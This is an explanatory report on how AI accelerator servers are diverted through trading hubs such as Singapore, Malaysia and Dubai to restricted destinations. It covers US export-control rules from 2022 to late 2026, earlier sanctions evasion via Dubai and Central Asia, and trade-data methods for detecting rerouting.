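# Detecting the re-export of AI chips through trading hubs to restricted destinations

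## How AI servers move through a trading hub and which rules apply

AI accelerators are chips built for training and running AI models. Buyers usually receive accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 and B200 inside servers, often eight to a machine. The United States restricts the sale of powerful accelerators to China, Russia, Iran and a number of other countries. Sellers have been able to supply trading hubs such as Singapore, Malaysia and Dubai more freely. A trading hub, or entrepôt, is a port or territory that imports goods largely to send them on to other countries. Some accelerators sold to buyers in these hubs have gone on, unaltered, to destinations the seller could not lawfully supply.

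A restricted destination is a country or buyer that may not receive the goods without a licence, or at all. Diversion is the movement of goods away from their declared or government-authorised buyer, place or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), apply to the goods abroad, even if they have never been in the United States.

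Re-export is mostly ordinary trade, so unlawful shipments are hard to pick out. Many known cases rest on charges or press reports rather than convictions. Detection depends on the records a shipment leaves behind and on which leg of the journey broke the law.

### One server and its papers

The following route is hypothetical, but each leg is common. Nvidia sells H100 accelerators to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, whose factory or contractor in Taiwan builds eight of them into a server. A distributor in Singapore buys the server and sells it to a company with a data centre in Malaysia. Some months later, the server is flown to Hong Kong.

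| Stage | Who owns the server | Documents | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Singapore | The server maker, then the distributor once title passes under the sale contract | Order, invoice, packing list, Taiwanese export declaration, air waybill, Singapore import declaration | The two firms, the freight forwarder and the airline; customs in Taiwan and in Singapore, each for its own declaration |
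| Singapore to Malaysia | The distributor, then the data-centre company | Second invoice, end-use certificate, Singapore export declaration, waybill or trucking note, Malaysian import declaration | The distributor, its customer and the carrier; customs in Singapore and Malaysia; the server maker if its contract gives it the right |
| Storage or use in Malaysia | The data-centre company, or a lessor that financed the purchase | Warehouse receipt, installation and warranty records, lease | The owner and the site operator; the server maker if it installs or services the machine |
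| Malaysia to Hong Kong | The data-centre company or a new buyer | Third invoice, Malaysian export declaration, air waybill, Hong Kong import declaration | The seller, the buyer and the carrier; customs in Malaysia and Hong Kong |

No authority in the right-hand column has records of the whole route. Taiwan's customs service has a declaration that lists Singapore as the destination, and it has no reason to expect a further leg. Hong Kong's has a declaration for a shipment that starts in Malaysia. The server's serial number would link the stages, but it normally appears on packing lists and warranty records, while customs declarations give a description, a code, a quantity and a value. Malaysia now requires a permit to export US-origin AI chips, which adds one record on the last leg.

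BIS is in a worse position than any of these customs services. Exporters file an electronic declaration with the US government when goods leave the United States, but this server was not shipped from there. BIS may have no documents about the server unless somebody applies for a licence or the agency requests records from a company or foreign government.

The invoices can also take a different route from the cargo. A Singapore distributor may buy the server and have it flown straight from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur, so the sale is Singaporean but the server never enters Singapore. Revenue booked in Singapore is therefore no guide to how many servers landed there. Nvidia recorded $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than a year earlier, but that total includes some of its revenue from Taiwan and China, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments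 to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

### Import, re-export, transit and free zones

Customs law distinguishes between import, re-export, transit and transshipment. A server is imported when it enters a country's customs territory for sale, use or storage there. If it later leaves without having been processed, it is re-exported. Transit means passing through a territory on the way to another, as when a truck carries the server from Singapore through Malaysia to Thailand. Transshipment means transferring the server between carriers during such a journey, for example from a flight arriving from Taipei to one leaving the same airport for Hong Kong. Transit and transshipment need not count as imports, and the formalities for both are usually lighter.

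The same shipment can fall into any of these categories, depending on its paperwork. If a single waybill covers the trip from Taipei to Hong Kong via Kuala Lumpur, the stop in Malaysia is a transshipment. If there are two waybills and the first names a Malaysian consignee, the shipment is an import into Malaysia followed by a re-export.

A free zone is an area inside a country where traders can land goods, store them and send them on without the usual duties and with lighter customs formalities. Whether these goods appear in the country's import figures depends on which of two systems its statistical office follows. Under the general system, statisticians count goods that cross the national border, so a server entering a free zone or customs warehouse is an import on arrival and a re-export on departure. Under the special system, they count goods that enter the domestic market. In the strict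 version, a server becomes an import only when it leaves the zone for a buyer inside the country, and a server sent from the zone to a foreign buyer never enters the figures.

Suppose 100 servers arrive in a zone, 40 go to a local data centre and 60 go abroad. A country using the general system will report 100 imports and 60 re-exports, while one using the strict special system will report 40 imports and no re-exports. If the 60 had only changed planes under through waybills, both countries would normally leave them out of their trade figures. An analyst who knew that the factory's country had exported 100 servers to the hub might find 60 missing from the hub's import figures, even though nobody had broken a rule or made a false statement.

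### What customs calls the server, and what BIS calls it

Customs services assign a new origin only after substantial processing. Unpacking, storing, repackaging or reselling a server does not qualify, so a server made in Taiwan that reaches Hong Kong from Malaysia is still a product of Taiwan. Hong Kong can record Taiwan as the country of origin and Malaysia as the country that sent it. The server will appear under Taiwan in a table arranged by origin and under Malaysia in one arranged by sending country, so neither table shows both where it was made and the hub it passed through.

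A workshop in a hub that builds accelerators into a new machine may well give the machine a new customs origin, but the accelerators remain under US control. The foreign direct product rule places goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment under the EAR, which is how US control reaches a server built in Taiwan. For advanced chips, BIS (2023) tied this rule to a list of destinations. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, extended it to items "destined to any location worldwide". That extension has outlasted the rest of the *AI Diffusion Rule*, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

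Customs and BIS also classify goods differently. Customs uses the HS code, an international code based on the kind of good. Heading 8471 covers automatic data-processing machines, from laptops to AI servers. Accelerator boards shipped separately often go under 8473.30, as computer parts, and bare processors under 8542.31. BIS uses the ECCN, the US export-control classification, which depends largely on performance. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers containing them.

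The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, not counting the sparsity feature that raises the advertised figure. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, which is above the main 3A090 threshold of 4,800. HS codes don't include TPP. An office server and a machine with eight H100s can have the same six-digit code. One model of accelerator can also fall under three different HS codes, depending on how the seller packs it.

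AI servers don't have a single ECCN either. Many products that contain advanced chips already had another classification, for instance because they encrypt data. In 2023, BIS added ".z" paragraphs to nine ECCNs to cover these products, so a controlled server may be classified under an ECCN such as 5A992.z instead of 4A090. ECCNs and customs codes can't be matched one-to-one, and any count of AI servers from customs data starts with an estimate of their share of a broad code.

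### Sanctions and export controls

Sanctions and export controls are different, though writers on chip smuggling often use the terms interchangeably. Sanctions restrict dealings with a country, company or person, and can cover payments, services, shipping and insurance as well as goods. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most US sanctions. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, destination, user and use.

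A bank can breach sanctions by moving money for an Iranian company, even if no goods move. An exporter who sends an H100 to an ordinary university in Shanghai without a licence breaches export controls, even if the university is on no list. Russia and Iran are subject to both regimes. Export controls mainly govern the accelerator trade with China, which limits what a seller can learn by checking a customer's name against a sanctions list.

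### The US rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They created new export control classification numbers (ECCNs) for advanced chips and the computers containing them, and required licences for exports to China, which in US export-control law includes Hong Kong. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia and Dubai did not need these licences.

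A year later, in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 of the EAR, with exceptions for some close partners. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The United Arab Emirates is in D:4, so shipments to Dubai now needed licences, though with a presumption that BIS would approve them. The extension did not cover Singapore or Malaysia as destinations. The rule also introduced a headquarters test, which required a licence for sales to any company that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. This applied wherever the company took delivery, including in Singapore.

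The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have set up tiered licensing worldwide, including for the hubs. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS left the text in the regulations, which caused problems later.

H200-class chips got separate treatment on 15 January 2026. In BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency replaced its presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits and the newer B200 is not. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

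- US customers will suffer no delay in their own orders;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the volume shipped to US customers for use in the United States;
- the recipient screens its users, including those who connect remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested each shipment, if only by sample.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Re-exports and exports from any other country still face the presumption of denial. The change therefore makes no difference to an H200 server in a Malaysian warehouse, and a server built in Taiwan has to pass through the United States to qualify. Before 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence of diversion, but an investigator now has to rule out a licence first.

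The AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips from its old section of the EAR into a new worldwide licence requirement. BIS then declined to enforce the worldwide requirement, though its text remained, and by the spring of 2026 some exporters were asking whether the headquarters test had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence, as they had since November 2023. The guidance allowed bona fide data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had until further notice.

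CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treated the guidance as a response to genuine confusion in the industry. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed, and put its possible length at 18 months. That looks too long if the gap opened with the May 2025 announcement, which came little more than a year before the guidance. Either way, a seller who supplied a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore during that year can claim to have honestly misread the rules, and a prosecutor would have to address that defense.

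### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The current rule is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately while BIS still accepts comments. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". BIS (2026) says in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule.

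The main change for the hubs is a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there and can add other countries. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the company making the shipment or transfer reports it. An American cloud company can therefore still equip a site in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor cannot. Dubai is not on the list because the older country-group requirement already covers it, and the new rule restores that requirement in the text of the EAR.

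The second part covers data centres anywhere in the world that serve Chinese companies. Until this rule, renting out computing power from chips that stayed in the hub was generally outside US export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to their subsidiaries. That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, or 95 eight-chip servers. According to Morrison Foerster, sites that share work over a network count as one, and an operator that begins serving such customers after delivery also needs a licence, even if it wasn't involved in the original sale. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social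 media companies.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Goods already in transit when the rule appeared may qualify for a conditional 30-day clause. The agency also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system.

One week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro had passed this on to their buyers, according to the summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The report does not mention Brazil, the fifth country in the rule. The Financial Times relied on three people familiar with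 the matter, who did not know whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment, so the halt remains unconfirmed.

It is at least plausible, because neither sellers nor cloud companies seem to know yet how to comply. One cloud executive, quoted secondhand by TechSpot, complained of a "new rule but no guidance on execution". TechSpot also reports that bankers are withholding about $500 million in credit from Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to supply computing power to TikTok's parent, ByteDance.

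### Where the offence begins

For most of the period since 2022, the first sale in a diversion case needed no licence. The table shows the licence rules for an H100 server, excluding sales to buyers that BIS had listed by name.

| Period | Buyer in Singapore or Malaysia without a parent in a restricted country | Chinese company's subsidiary there | Buyer in China or Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to 16 November 2023 | No licence | No licence | Licence |
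| 17 November 2023 to May 2025 | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| May 2025 to 30 May 2026 | No licence | Licence, though some exporters doubted it | Licence |
| 31 May to 18 November 2026 | No licence | Licence, expressly confirmed | Licence |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Licence, unless the buyer is US-headquartered | Licence | Licence |

If the server in the earlier example reached Malaysia in 2024, and the distributor and the data-centre company were what they appeared to be, the sales from Taiwan to Singapore and from Singapore to Malaysia were lawful and all the documents about them were accurate. The offence began with the flight to Hong Kong, which was an unlicensed re-export to China. By then the server maker had been paid, and it had no documents from that leg.

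The rules apply differently if someone planned the onward journey from the start. Under the EAR, an export that passes through one country on its way to another is an export to the second, so a seller who knew that the server was bound for Hong Kong needed a licence to ship it from Taiwan. Sellers count as knowing if they were aware of a high probability that the server would go there, and BIS can infer knowledge if they deliberately avoided the facts. If the seller did not know because the buyer lied about the user or the site, the false statement can itself be an offence, even before the server moves on.

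For past shipments to a hub, investigators can therefore seldom rely on a missing licence as evidence. The proof has to come from the onward leg or from a lie in the paperwork for an earlier leg. For new shipments to the five countries, a missing licence is now itself a warning sign, unless the buyer is American. Servers delivered before November 2026 needed no licence on arrival, but an owner in Malaysia now needs one to sell them to a local company, unless the buyer has a US parent.

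## How earlier sanctions were evaded through re-export hubs

Most public evidence of restricted goods reaching Iran through Dubai comes from criminal cases and nuclear inspections, which show how individual deals worked. For Russia after February 2022, economists have used customs figures from dozens of countries to estimate how much got through.

### Dubai as a route to Iran

The United States banned nearly all trade with Iran in 1995 and restricted foreigners from re-exporting American goods there. The United Arab Emirates had no such embargo. Dubai is a short sea crossing from the Iranian coast, has long had a large community of Iranian merchants, and opened its Jebel Ali free zone in 1985. Foreigners could fully own a company in the zone, while most companies elsewhere in the country needed a majority Emirati partner. An Iranian buyer could set up a trading firm there, order from an American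 supplier as a Dubai customer, and ship the goods across the Gulf. The supplier's papers would accurately record the shipment to Dubai but not the onward shipment to Iran.

The best-documented case is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium-enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, Khan and a group of European and Asian businessmen sold centrifuge technology, which can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Iran later showed the International Atomic Energy Agency a one-page offer from 1987 for centrifuge parts.

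Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled much of the logistics for A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. According to a Malaysian police report of February 2004, Tahir said that two containers of used centrifuge parts went from Pakistan to Dubai in 1994 or 1995, then on to Iran in an Iranian-owned merchant ship. He said the buyer paid about $3 million in Emirati cash, which arrived in two briefcases at a Dubai flat that Khan used. Malaysia detained Tahir without trial until 2008, so no court tested this account.

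A later order, for Libya, had more steps. The network ordered 14 types of part from a Malaysian engineering company, Scomi Precision Engineering, which said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Scomi sent four consignments to a Dubai trading company between December 2002 and August 2003. From Dubai the parts left for Libya on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. American and British intelligence agencies had been watching the network, and in October 2003 the shipowner agreed to divert the vessel to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers. They missed another container, which reached Libya, and the Libyan government disclosed it in March 2004.

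The Malaysian exporter had a genuine order from a real company in Dubai, so customs officers had little reason to stop the parts. The search was incomplete even when the right ship was in port. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in 2004 but later withdrew the confession. In 2012, a Swiss court convicted three suppliers to Khan's network, Friedrich Tinner and his two sons, after they admitted the charges.

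Ordinary electronics also moved through re-export hubs. In 2006 BIS imposed a licence requirement on sales to Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company, because it believed that parts Mayrow had bought were turning up in roadside bombs in Iraq. BIS later extended the order to other firms it linked to Mayrow. In 2008 US prosecutors charged eight people and eight companies with sending goods to Iran through Dubai and other places. The alleged shipments included some 12,000 microcontrollers and 5,000 integrated circuits, which were small, cheap parts with many civilian uses.

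The US government also put pressure on the hub itself. In February 2007 BIS proposed stricter licensing for a new group of countries where diversion was common. The Emirates passed an export-control law that August, and BIS never completed the proposal. BIS used much the same approach in November 2026, when it named Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in its new licensing rule.

### Why a hub makes evasion cheaper

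Most hub trade has an innocent explanation. Hubs have frequent flights and sailings, warehouses, banks, and traders who know buyers in many countries. In a 2008 study of Hong Kong's trade with mainland China, Raymond Fisman, Peter Moustakerski and Shang-Jin Wei proposed another explanation, tariff evasion. For each product, they compared the goods sent to China directly with those sent through Hong Kong. The higher the Chinese tariff on a product, the larger the share that went through Hong Kong, even though the detour did not legally reduce the tax.

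One study concluded that traders in Hong Kong helped importers evade Chinese tariffs. When an American exporter sells directly to Shanghai, Chinese customs can check the exporter's invoice. If the exporter sells to Hong Kong instead, a local trader writes a new invoice for the final leg and can understate the value or misdescribe the goods. Hong Kong charges no tariff on most imports, so nobody has a reason to misreport them on arrival.

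For sanctioned goods, the new invoice changes the destination instead of the price. A trader's expected profit on each unit is roughly:

profit = price in the restricted destination − price in the hub − extra freight and fees − (chance of getting caught × loss if caught)

Suppose a server costs $300,000 in the hub and sells for $450,000 in the restricted destination. If freight and middlemen cost $40,000, and the trader estimates a 10% chance of losing $400,000, the expected profit is $70,000. A control that raises that chance to 30% would turn this into an expected loss of $10,000. Sanctions can therefore work without blocking every route, though a shortage in the restricted destination may push the price up until the trade is profitable again.

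*The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the EU's bans on exports to Russia raised trade costs by only 19%, about as much as a moderate tariff would. A ban that works as intended should make trade prohibitively expensive.

### Russia's new routes after February 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and others banned many exports to Russia. CEPII (2025), a French economics institute, counted restrictions on 2,067 of the 4,646 products that Russia had been importing. Russian buyers could switch to a new supplier, such as a Chinese manufacturer, or get the same Western goods through a third country. Economists call the change of supplier "trade diversion", which is unrelated to diversion in the export-control sense. Only buying through a third country evades the sanctions,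 but both practices raise a neutral country's exports to Russia.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, looked for such rerouting in monthly exports from the EU and Britain between January 2017 and December 2023. They focused on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can travel between the members with few checks, much as they do inside the EU.

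Exports to the three countries rose sharply, but that alone proves little, since their economies might have been growing or Russian emigrants might have been spending money there. The economists therefore made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, sanctioned goods against other goods, and the three countries against the rest of the world. In simplified form, they estimated:

log(exports) = β × (after sanctions × sanctioned product × destination group) + other effects

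The "other effects" account for each country's usual demand for each product, worldwide changes in each product's trade, and each country's general boom or slump. Suppose exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia rise to 2.5 times their old level and exports of other goods to twice theirs, while both grow by 10% elsewhere. The estimate is (2.5 ÷ 2) ÷ (1.1 ÷ 1.1) = 1.25, an extra 25%. The estimate excludes the doubling common to both kinds of goods, even if some of that increase also ended up in Russia.

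On this measure, EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 25 to 45%. The three countries' own exports of these goods to Russia rose to about 3.3 times the level that the trend in other goods would suggest. Sanctioned and other goods had followed similar paths until the invasion, so the later divergence is unlikely to be a coincidence. New routes appeared within two to four months.

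Some traders may also have misdescribed their goods. EU sanctions cover industrial X-ray machines but not dental ones, and the two have neighbouring customs codes. Chupilkin and colleagues checked 1,379 product codes that resembled sanctioned ones and found no sign that misdescription mattered much overall. Traders using a hub could describe the goods correctly and give a false destination instead.

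An earlier figure from *Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey* (ifo Institute, Germany, 2024) is harder to use. According to the paper's press release, exports of critical goods to Russia in 2022 from the three countries plus Uzbekistan and Türkiye were 50 times higher than the same five countries' exports of general goods to all destinations in 2019. This can't be literally true, because Türkiye alone exported about $180 billion of goods in 2019, and 50 times that is roughly five times Russia's annual economic output. The number presumably comes from an average or an index of growth, so it is evidence of a surge but doesn't measure its size.

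Türkiye's exports to Russia dipped for two months after the invasion of Ukraine and then rose well above their previous level, with the largest increases in sanctioned dual-use and industrial goods. The United Arab Emirates publishes no trade figures by product. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) notes that the KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, had earlier traced about 5% of Russia's 2023 imports of priority goods to the Emirates.

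Hong Kong replaced the sanctioning countries as Russia's largest source of processors and other integrated circuits, and is the closest parallel to the AI chip trade. The second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) suggests that most of these chips may still be Western products arriving by a new route. By contrast, Chinese factories could replace Western power converters, and by 2025 they supplied 95% of reported exports of converters to Russia. Hong Kong's chip sales did not make up for what Russia had lost, since Dutch suppliers alone had sold it about $20 million of such chips a month in 2021.

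### Goods that never arrived

Around half of the additional exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan apparently never arrived. For example, a truck leaves Germany with vehicle parts for a buyer in Kyrgyzstan, and German customs records an export to Kyrgyzstan. Somebody unloads the truck on the way through Russia, so Kyrgyz customs records nothing. Since there is no customs border between Russia and Kazakhstan, no official there would notice that the truck had failed to leave Russia. The German seller may not know that the parts stayed in Russia either.

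Chupilkin and colleagues found these goods by mirror comparison, which compares the imports that the three countries reported with the exports that EU countries and Britain reported. The two figures were close from 2017 to 2021. For vehicle parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan reported between 89 and 110% of the value that the exporting countries recorded in those years, but 30% in 2022. For one group of engine parts, the share fell from 95% to 17%. Across all products, more than $2 billion of goods were missing from the import figures in 2022, and again in 2023.

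Small gaps are normal in such data because import values include freight and insurance and goods may arrive the following year, but these causes do not explain a sudden drop in only three countries. The economists also tested India, which trades heavily with both Russia and the EU but doesn't border the customs union, and found no increase in missing goods. For other neutral neighbours the effect was about a tenth as large, plausibly because trucks leaving the customs union pass a border post that records their exit.

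Comparing importers' and exporters' trade records has exposed a detour through Russia before. In March 2017, Ukraine blockaded the separatist-held, coal-producing Donbas region. Russia then reported a sharp increase in anthracite imports from Ukraine, while Ukraine reported no such exports. At the same time, Ukraine's purchases of Russian anthracite rose from almost nothing. Fisman, Marcolongo and Wu, in *The Undoing of Economic Sanctions*, interpret this as Donbas coal leaving through Russia. Ukraine seems to have bought back some of the coal it had blockaded.

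The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and extended the ban to industrial goods in June. The share of dual-use goods that went missing then fell relative to other goods, but some still disappeared. A complete ban would hurt legitimate importers in landlocked countries such as Kyrgyzstan, which have few other routes to Europe.

### How much still reached Russia

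Estimates of the sanctions' overall effect differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Several use the Common High Priority List, which the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan drew up together. It contains 50 customs codes for goods that Russia needs for weapons, and officials and exporters can watch 50 codes much more closely than 2,000. The list has six tiers. Tier 1 is integrated circuits, and lower tiers include radio equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

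The KSE Institute (2024) made an early count of priority goods. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) used Russian customs data to study sanctioned goods in general, comparing each product from each country before and after the ban. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025) estimated how far trade rerouted through the three countries made up for lost direct trade in *The Eurasian Roundabout*, a later version of their work.

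| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KSE Institute | Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods in January–October 2023 with the period before sanctions | Down 10%, to $8.77 billion |
| Makarin and Nigmatulina | Sanctioned and other varieties, before and after the war began | Sanctioned varieties down 60%; total imports of the same products down 31% |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Rerouted EU and British exports in 2022–23 with the sanctions' impact | Less than 10% offset; more than half for numerous products |
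| Scheckenhofer and colleagues | EU exports of military goods after pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 with the pre-war level | Down to 8% of the pre-war level |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Priority goods that partner countries report sending to Russia, before and during the war | Down by more than half for an extended period |

The 10% decline and the fall by more than half come from the same institute and cover similar goods. Different data sources probably explain some of the difference. Until 2023, researchers could get fairly complete Russian customs records of individual shipments. The newer tracker relies on what other countries report selling to Russia, and these countries have a reason to hide sensitive sales. Risinger and colleagues found that partner countries' figures fall well short of the Russian records, and that China and Hong Kong account for much of the gap.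 The true decline is therefore likely smaller than the tracker shows.

Shipment records also identify the manufacturer, which national statistics leave out. Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2024) attributes 41% of the $8.77 billion in goods to Chinese companies, 25.5% to American companies and 7% to Taiwanese companies. A quarter of the trade was still in American products almost two years into the war, when direct American sales had all but stopped.

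The trade rerouted through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan was small compared with the trade Russia lost, but it mattered for particular products. For laptops, which share a customs heading with AI servers, exports to the three countries rose by more than direct exports to Russia fell. In 2022, the additional trade of Armenia and Kyrgyzstan with the EU, Britain and the United States was equivalent to 8 to 11% of their annual economic output, which gave their governments little reason to stop it.

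Russian buyers also paid more. The average price of goods going from the three countries to Russia rose by about 70%, though some of that may reflect a shift to more expensive products. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for priority goods. Russia's overall premium over the world market price was below 50% for most of the war. Both figures depend heavily on how analysts treat outliers and mixed product codes.

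### Clauses, warnings and bans

From March 2024 the EU required exporters to put a "no re-export to Russia" clause into contracts for the most sensitive goods, including those on the Common High Priority List. The rule applies to sales outside the EU, except to close partners such as the United States and Japan. The contract must include a remedy, for instance a penalty or the right to cancel, and a seller who learns of a breach must tell the authorities.

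A contract clause against re-export binds only the first buyer, and a shell company in Dubai may have no assets by the time anyone sues. The clause can still help investigators, because the buyer cannot claim ignorance of the restriction. The EU adopted a similar clause for oil tankers in April 2026, in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506*. A tanker seller who makes proper checks, obtains the buyer's promise and acts in good faith is not liable if the buyer breaks it.

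Threats against banks seem to have worked faster. In December 2023 a US executive order authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. India's monthly exports to Russia of discrete electronic components and other goods in the same tier ranged from $1 million to $10 million in 2023. They reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then dropped to $7 million in September. The US deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, had reportedly sent a warning letter to the Indian Banks' Association in July.

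Risinger and colleagues see this as an example of how effective American threats can be. The timing fits only loosely, since the trade peaked a month after the letter. The surge also coincided with reported shipments of AI servers from India to Russia. If a few large orders produced the peak, exports might have fallen even without the letter. Prices also give the theory little support. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate increase in the prices Russia paid China after the executive order, although greater risk should have made sellers charge more.

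The evidence for the role of banks in general is better. Sellers of some goods usually require a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay once the shipping documents are in order. The banks at both ends have to check their customers. Chupilkin and colleagues found much less rerouting in these goods than in goods usually sold without a letter of credit.

Malaysia's priority exports to Russia, mostly bearings and other mechanical parts, peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025. It is unclear whether the trade ended or moved, because shipments rerouted through a country that publishes no trade figures would not appear in the data. When the tracker's first edition came out, Thailand's latest published figures were for February 2025, when its exports reached a record $32 million. Kazakhstan's published figures stopped a year earlier.

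In April 2026, the EU banned exports to Kyrgyzstan of metalworking machining centres and data-transmission equipment such as network routers. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *The EU's 20th sanctions package against Russia*, this was the first use of a power the EU had held since June 2023. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyzstan's imports of priority goods from the EU were almost nine times their pre-war level, and its exports of such goods to Russia were 13 times their pre-war level. The Council of the European Union concluded that the Kyrgyz authorities had repeatedly failed to act.

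The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, argued that the goods "are not produced in Kyrgyzstan and are not used here", as quoted in mts.kg's *The volumes of imported machinery and radio equipment in Kyrgyzstan have attracted*. He conceded that the amounts were small. The Kyrgyz economic authorities attributed the growth in trade to domestic demand and new equipment for mines and power plants, according to 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan refutes reports of thousand percent surge in imports from Europe*. They pointed out that trade with Germany had grown just over threefold, from $79.4 million to $256.8 million. But that figure covers all goods, so it can't be used to rebut a complaint about the priority list.

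No published study yet measures the effect of the Kyrgyz ban. By mid-2026 direct sales from the sanctioning countries to Russia had almost vanished, and China's share of reported priority goods was 75–85%, up from under a third before the war. The EU was still adding intermediaries to its lists, and later in 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a package listing 51 more entities, 27 of them outside Russia, including 14 in China and Hong Kong.

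### What carries over to AI servers

Like the goods in the Russian trade, AI servers fall under customs codes too broad to single them out. Traders rerouting goods to Russia set up new routes within months, but national trade figures can arrive a year late or not at all, so an investigator who relies on them may be studying a route that traders have already left.

The missing-goods method would need some changes for AI chips, because it depended on trucks crossing Russia to reach other countries, and a direct flight from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur doesn't cross mainland China. A shipment that stopped in Hong Kong could go missing in a similar way if someone took delivery there and the Malaysian buyer never complained.

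AI servers are also light for their value, so a few cargo flights can carry a large trade. An eight-chip H100 server costs very roughly $300,000 and weighs about 130 kilograms, which works out to about $2,300 a kilogram. The $2 billion of European goods that went missing each year would buy about 6,700 of these servers, weighing some 870 tonnes in total. That is about nine loads for a large cargo jet, whereas vehicle parts of the same value would fill thousands of trucks. Freight costs are therefore no obstacle to a long detour, and customs officers have far fewer shipments to notice.

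On the other hand, few companies make AI servers, whereas thousands of factories make bearings, and Russia found new sellers when its old ones withdrew. Nvidia dominates the supply of advanced accelerators, so its decision alone can stop new deliveries to a whole region, as reportedly happened in November 2026. Buyers in China can turn to domestic chips, but if these are worse or scarce, the reward for smuggling Nvidia's remains high. Nvidia's decision also doesn't affect servers already in a hub.

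Ukrainian investigators regularly find Western chips in Russian weapons, but a cheap chip may have passed through several distributors in a batch of thousands, and its markings seldom identify the buyer. A server maker can normally match a serial number to the first customer, but an investigator first needs to see the machine or a document that lists the number. Diverted servers are harder to examine than missile wreckage because they usually sit in private data centres.

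Large server purchases often need bank financing, so banks' checks could be more useful for them than they were for small electronics. A buyer who paid in physical cash would avoid these checks, as Khan's Iranian customers did.

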